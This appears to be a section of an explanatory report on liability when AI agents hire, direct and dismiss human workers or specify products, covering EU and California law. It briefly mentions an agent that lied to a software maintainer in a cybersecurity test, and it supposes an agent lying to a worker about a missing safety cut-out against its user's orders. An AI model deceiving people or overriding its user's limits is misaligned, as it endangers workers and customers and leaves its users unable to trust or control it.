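If the worker is in the European Union, the most relevant law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers digital labour platforms, which are services that organise paid work at a client's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It also covers platforms based outside the EU if the work takes place in the EU.

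A single soldering job can fall under the directive, because its preamble mentions both "one-off" and repeated requests. But the preamble excludes websites that only display offers or requests for work. To count as a platform, a site must play a significant role in matching clients with workers.

RentAHuman could argue that it is only a noticeboard, because agents search the profiles and choose the workers themselves. A worker could answer that the site also handles payments and settles disputes. The preamble says that organising work can include processing payments, but not that processing payments is enough on its own. A court would also have to look at how the site's software ranks or selects workers.

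Even if the site is a platform, it owes safety duties only to workers who are, or legally should be, employees. For these workers, it must assess the accident risks of its automated systems and introduce protective measures. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls a worker, a court must presume that the worker is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

This presumption fits agent-directed work badly. An agent that dictates every step, demands photographs and can withhold payment has considerable control over the worker. But the agent belongs to the client, and the presumption concerns the relationship between the worker and the platform. The platform could argue that it never told the worker how to do the job. The worker would then have to rely on ordinary national law. Under that law, a client who carelessly gives dangerous instructions may be liable, but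 a self-employed worker is often responsible for much of their own safety.

The directive does give self-employed workers some rights. A human must make any decision to suspend or close their account. If software refuses them payment, the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks, unless the worker counts as a business user under an earlier EU law. These rights would help a worker whose photographs an automated check had wrongly rejected, but they would not make the wiring instructions safer.

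The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) says the directive applies to more than gig-economy firms. Many other companies may fall within its scope if they provide services through a website or app and use automated systems to organise the work. It is doubtful whether the directive covers a company that hires one person to solder its own switches, but one whose agent finds and directs assemblers for hundreds of customers would look much more like a platform.

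Most EU governments have yet to put the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that several other countries already had laws covering parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). A worker in Germany generally cannot use the directive against a private website until German law changes, though the European Commission can sue governments that missed the deadline.

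### Software that manages or dismisses people

The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended to recruit people, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or evaluate their performance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

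The Act sets no minimum length for a job, so it could cover an agent that picks a solderer and grades photographs of the joints. But the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and the developer of a general agent may never have intended it to manage workers. A company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties. It is unclear whether asking an agent to get one board soldered counts as high-risk use.

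California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone by relying solely on an automated system. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a person must corroborate any such decision that rests mainly on software, and the employer must give the employee a written notice that includes a human contact. If SB 947 had been in force, someone would have had to check the employee's record before Luna, the San Francisco shop agent, dismissed them for lateness.

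The National Law Review reports that SB 947 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) gives 1 July 2027. The later date is more likely, since Allwork.Space reported it from the bill while the bill was still before the legislature.

It is also unclear whether the law protects freelancers. An earlier version counted independent contractors as workers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and a version analysed by the California State Assembly covered "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account. Accounts of the signed law mention only discipline and dismissal. A client that rejects a freelancer's soldering job and never hires them again has probably neither disciplined nor dismissed them.

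| Law | When it applies | Does it reach a one-off task set by an agent? | What the worker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 | Yes if a platform organises the work, no if a site only displays offers | Reasons for refused payment; safety duties only if the worker counts as an employee |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Possibly, if the agent selects or evaluates the worker | Human oversight of the agent |
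| California's SB 947 | Probably from 1 July 2027 | Probably not | A person's review before discipline or dismissal |

### The customer's claim

The burned customer is in a much stronger position than the worker, at least in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. A company that has others design or make a product counts as its manufacturer, so the greenhouse company is liable for the switch even though an agent chose the relay.

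The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the national laws that put the directive into effect, and it is unclear how many will be ready.

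The customer has to prove that the switch was defective and that the defect caused the burn. This is fairly easy if the switch caught fire in normal use, because a court must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, which could include the agent's logs and the bill of materials. If the company fails to produce relevant evidence, the court presumes that the switch was defective, so deleting the project record could weaken the company's case.

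The company has few defences. It can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, but this defect was discoverable because the relay's rating was in the catalogue. Bad soldering would not reduce what the company owes the customer, though carelessness by the customer might. If the agent later sends the switches faulty firmware, the company is also liable for that, even if the switches were safe when they left the warehouse.

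Compensation covers injuries, private property and private data. If the fire also destroyed a greenhouse used only for business, its owner would need a different legal basis for a claim.

### Who else might have to pay

If the company is outside the EU, its importer is also liable. When several businesses are liable for the same injury, the customer can usually collect the full amount from any one of them. That business can then try to recover a share from the others. The relay's maker probably isn't liable, because the relay worked as described in its data sheet and the fault was in the switch's design.

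The worker's liability is less certain. A manufacturer is anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces" a product, which could include a person who solders 20 switches for pay. Workers have a complete defence if they did not place the product on the market, and this worker could argue that only the company did so. A customer's lawyer might reply that the worker had already supplied the switches commercially by handing them to the company. Most customers would sue the company anyway, because it has a name, a shop and perhaps insurance.

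Whether the AI model's developer must pay is a harder question, and the directive supports arguments on both sides. It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The customer could therefore argue that a model that misreads safety ratings is itself defective. But the preamble also says information is not a product. The developer could argue that "use this relay" is wrong advice, like an error in a textbook, and that no part of the model was inside the switch.

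How the company built the switch could affect this argument. The directive also counts a digital manufacturing file as a product if it contains the information needed to make an object by controlling machines automatically. That includes the files that guide a factory's drills, but probably not written instructions for a person with a soldering iron. If a pick-and-place machine had fitted the wrong relay, the customer might therefore have an extra argument, although a court would still have to decide whether the developer or the company had made the file.

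A developer cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes the injured customer. The terms could still matter if the company tries to recover its payment from the developer, but how much they matter depends on national law.

### Machines and automated benches

A heater switch falls under safety rules for electrical equipment. A motorised roof opener for a commercial greenhouse would probably count as machinery, which the EU's new Machinery Regulation covers from 20 January 2027 (Northern Ireland Assembly). Some older guides give 14 January, the date before it was corrected (IBF Solutions). Machines placed on the market before 20 January 2027 remain under the 2006 rules (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Unlike a directive, the regulation applies directly, so governments do not have to write it into national law first.

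The regulation sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The requirements also cover software, autonomous systems and AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. They affect injury claims too, because a court hearing a product liability claim must presume that the roof opener is defective if it breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent the injury that happened.

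The 2026 regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties also exempted machinery from most of that Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before that date, general safety requirements will cover an AI-controlled machine, but the detailed requirements for high-risk AI may not.

This could affect a company that combines several machines into a bench like the one JARVIS uses, because the company may have a manufacturer's duties for the whole bench. An agent may also have written the programs that limit heat and speed on such a bench. Those programs are ordinary code once finished, so the future AI requirements might cover only the model that decides when to raise a limit.

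### When nobody chose the harmful act

Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person does not have to show who chose the relay, because liability does not depend on fault. The directive does not cover a hobbyist who builds the same switch for their own greenhouse, because the hobbyist never placed it on the market. If that switch burns a neighbour, the neighbour would normally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care.

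Each person involved has a plausible excuse. The hobbyist cannot read a data sheet and trusted the agent. The worker followed instructions that seemed sound. The developer tested the model and warned users that it makes mistakes. Even if all three are telling the truth, the neighbour could have a serious burn and no one to compensate them for it.

The law could make whoever deploys an agent liable for what it does, much as employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Anyone the agent harmed would then always have someone to sue, and the deployer would have a reason to buy insurance or have work such as wiring checked. But a hobbyist would have to pay for errors they had no way to spot. The agent's developer is better placed to prevent those errors and can spread the cost over millions of users.

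The alternative is to hold people responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. This is fairer to the hobbyist, but the neighbour may bear the loss. The rule works worst when an agent does something its user had forbidden. If an agent lied to the worker about a missing safety cut-out, as an agent in a cybersecurity test lied to a software maintainer in July, a court would have to decide whether the lie was foreseeable. Now that such tests are public, a developer would find it harder than a hobbyist to claim surprise.

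An approval gate makes it easier to find someone to blame, but that may be the wrong person. Suppose the hobbyist clicked "approve" on a parts list that gave the relay's part number but not its rating. The click would be strong evidence that a human had accepted the design, even though the hobbyist had no realistic chance of seeing the fault on that screen. A fair court would ask what the screen showed and whether its designer had reason to know that people approve most such requests without reading them.
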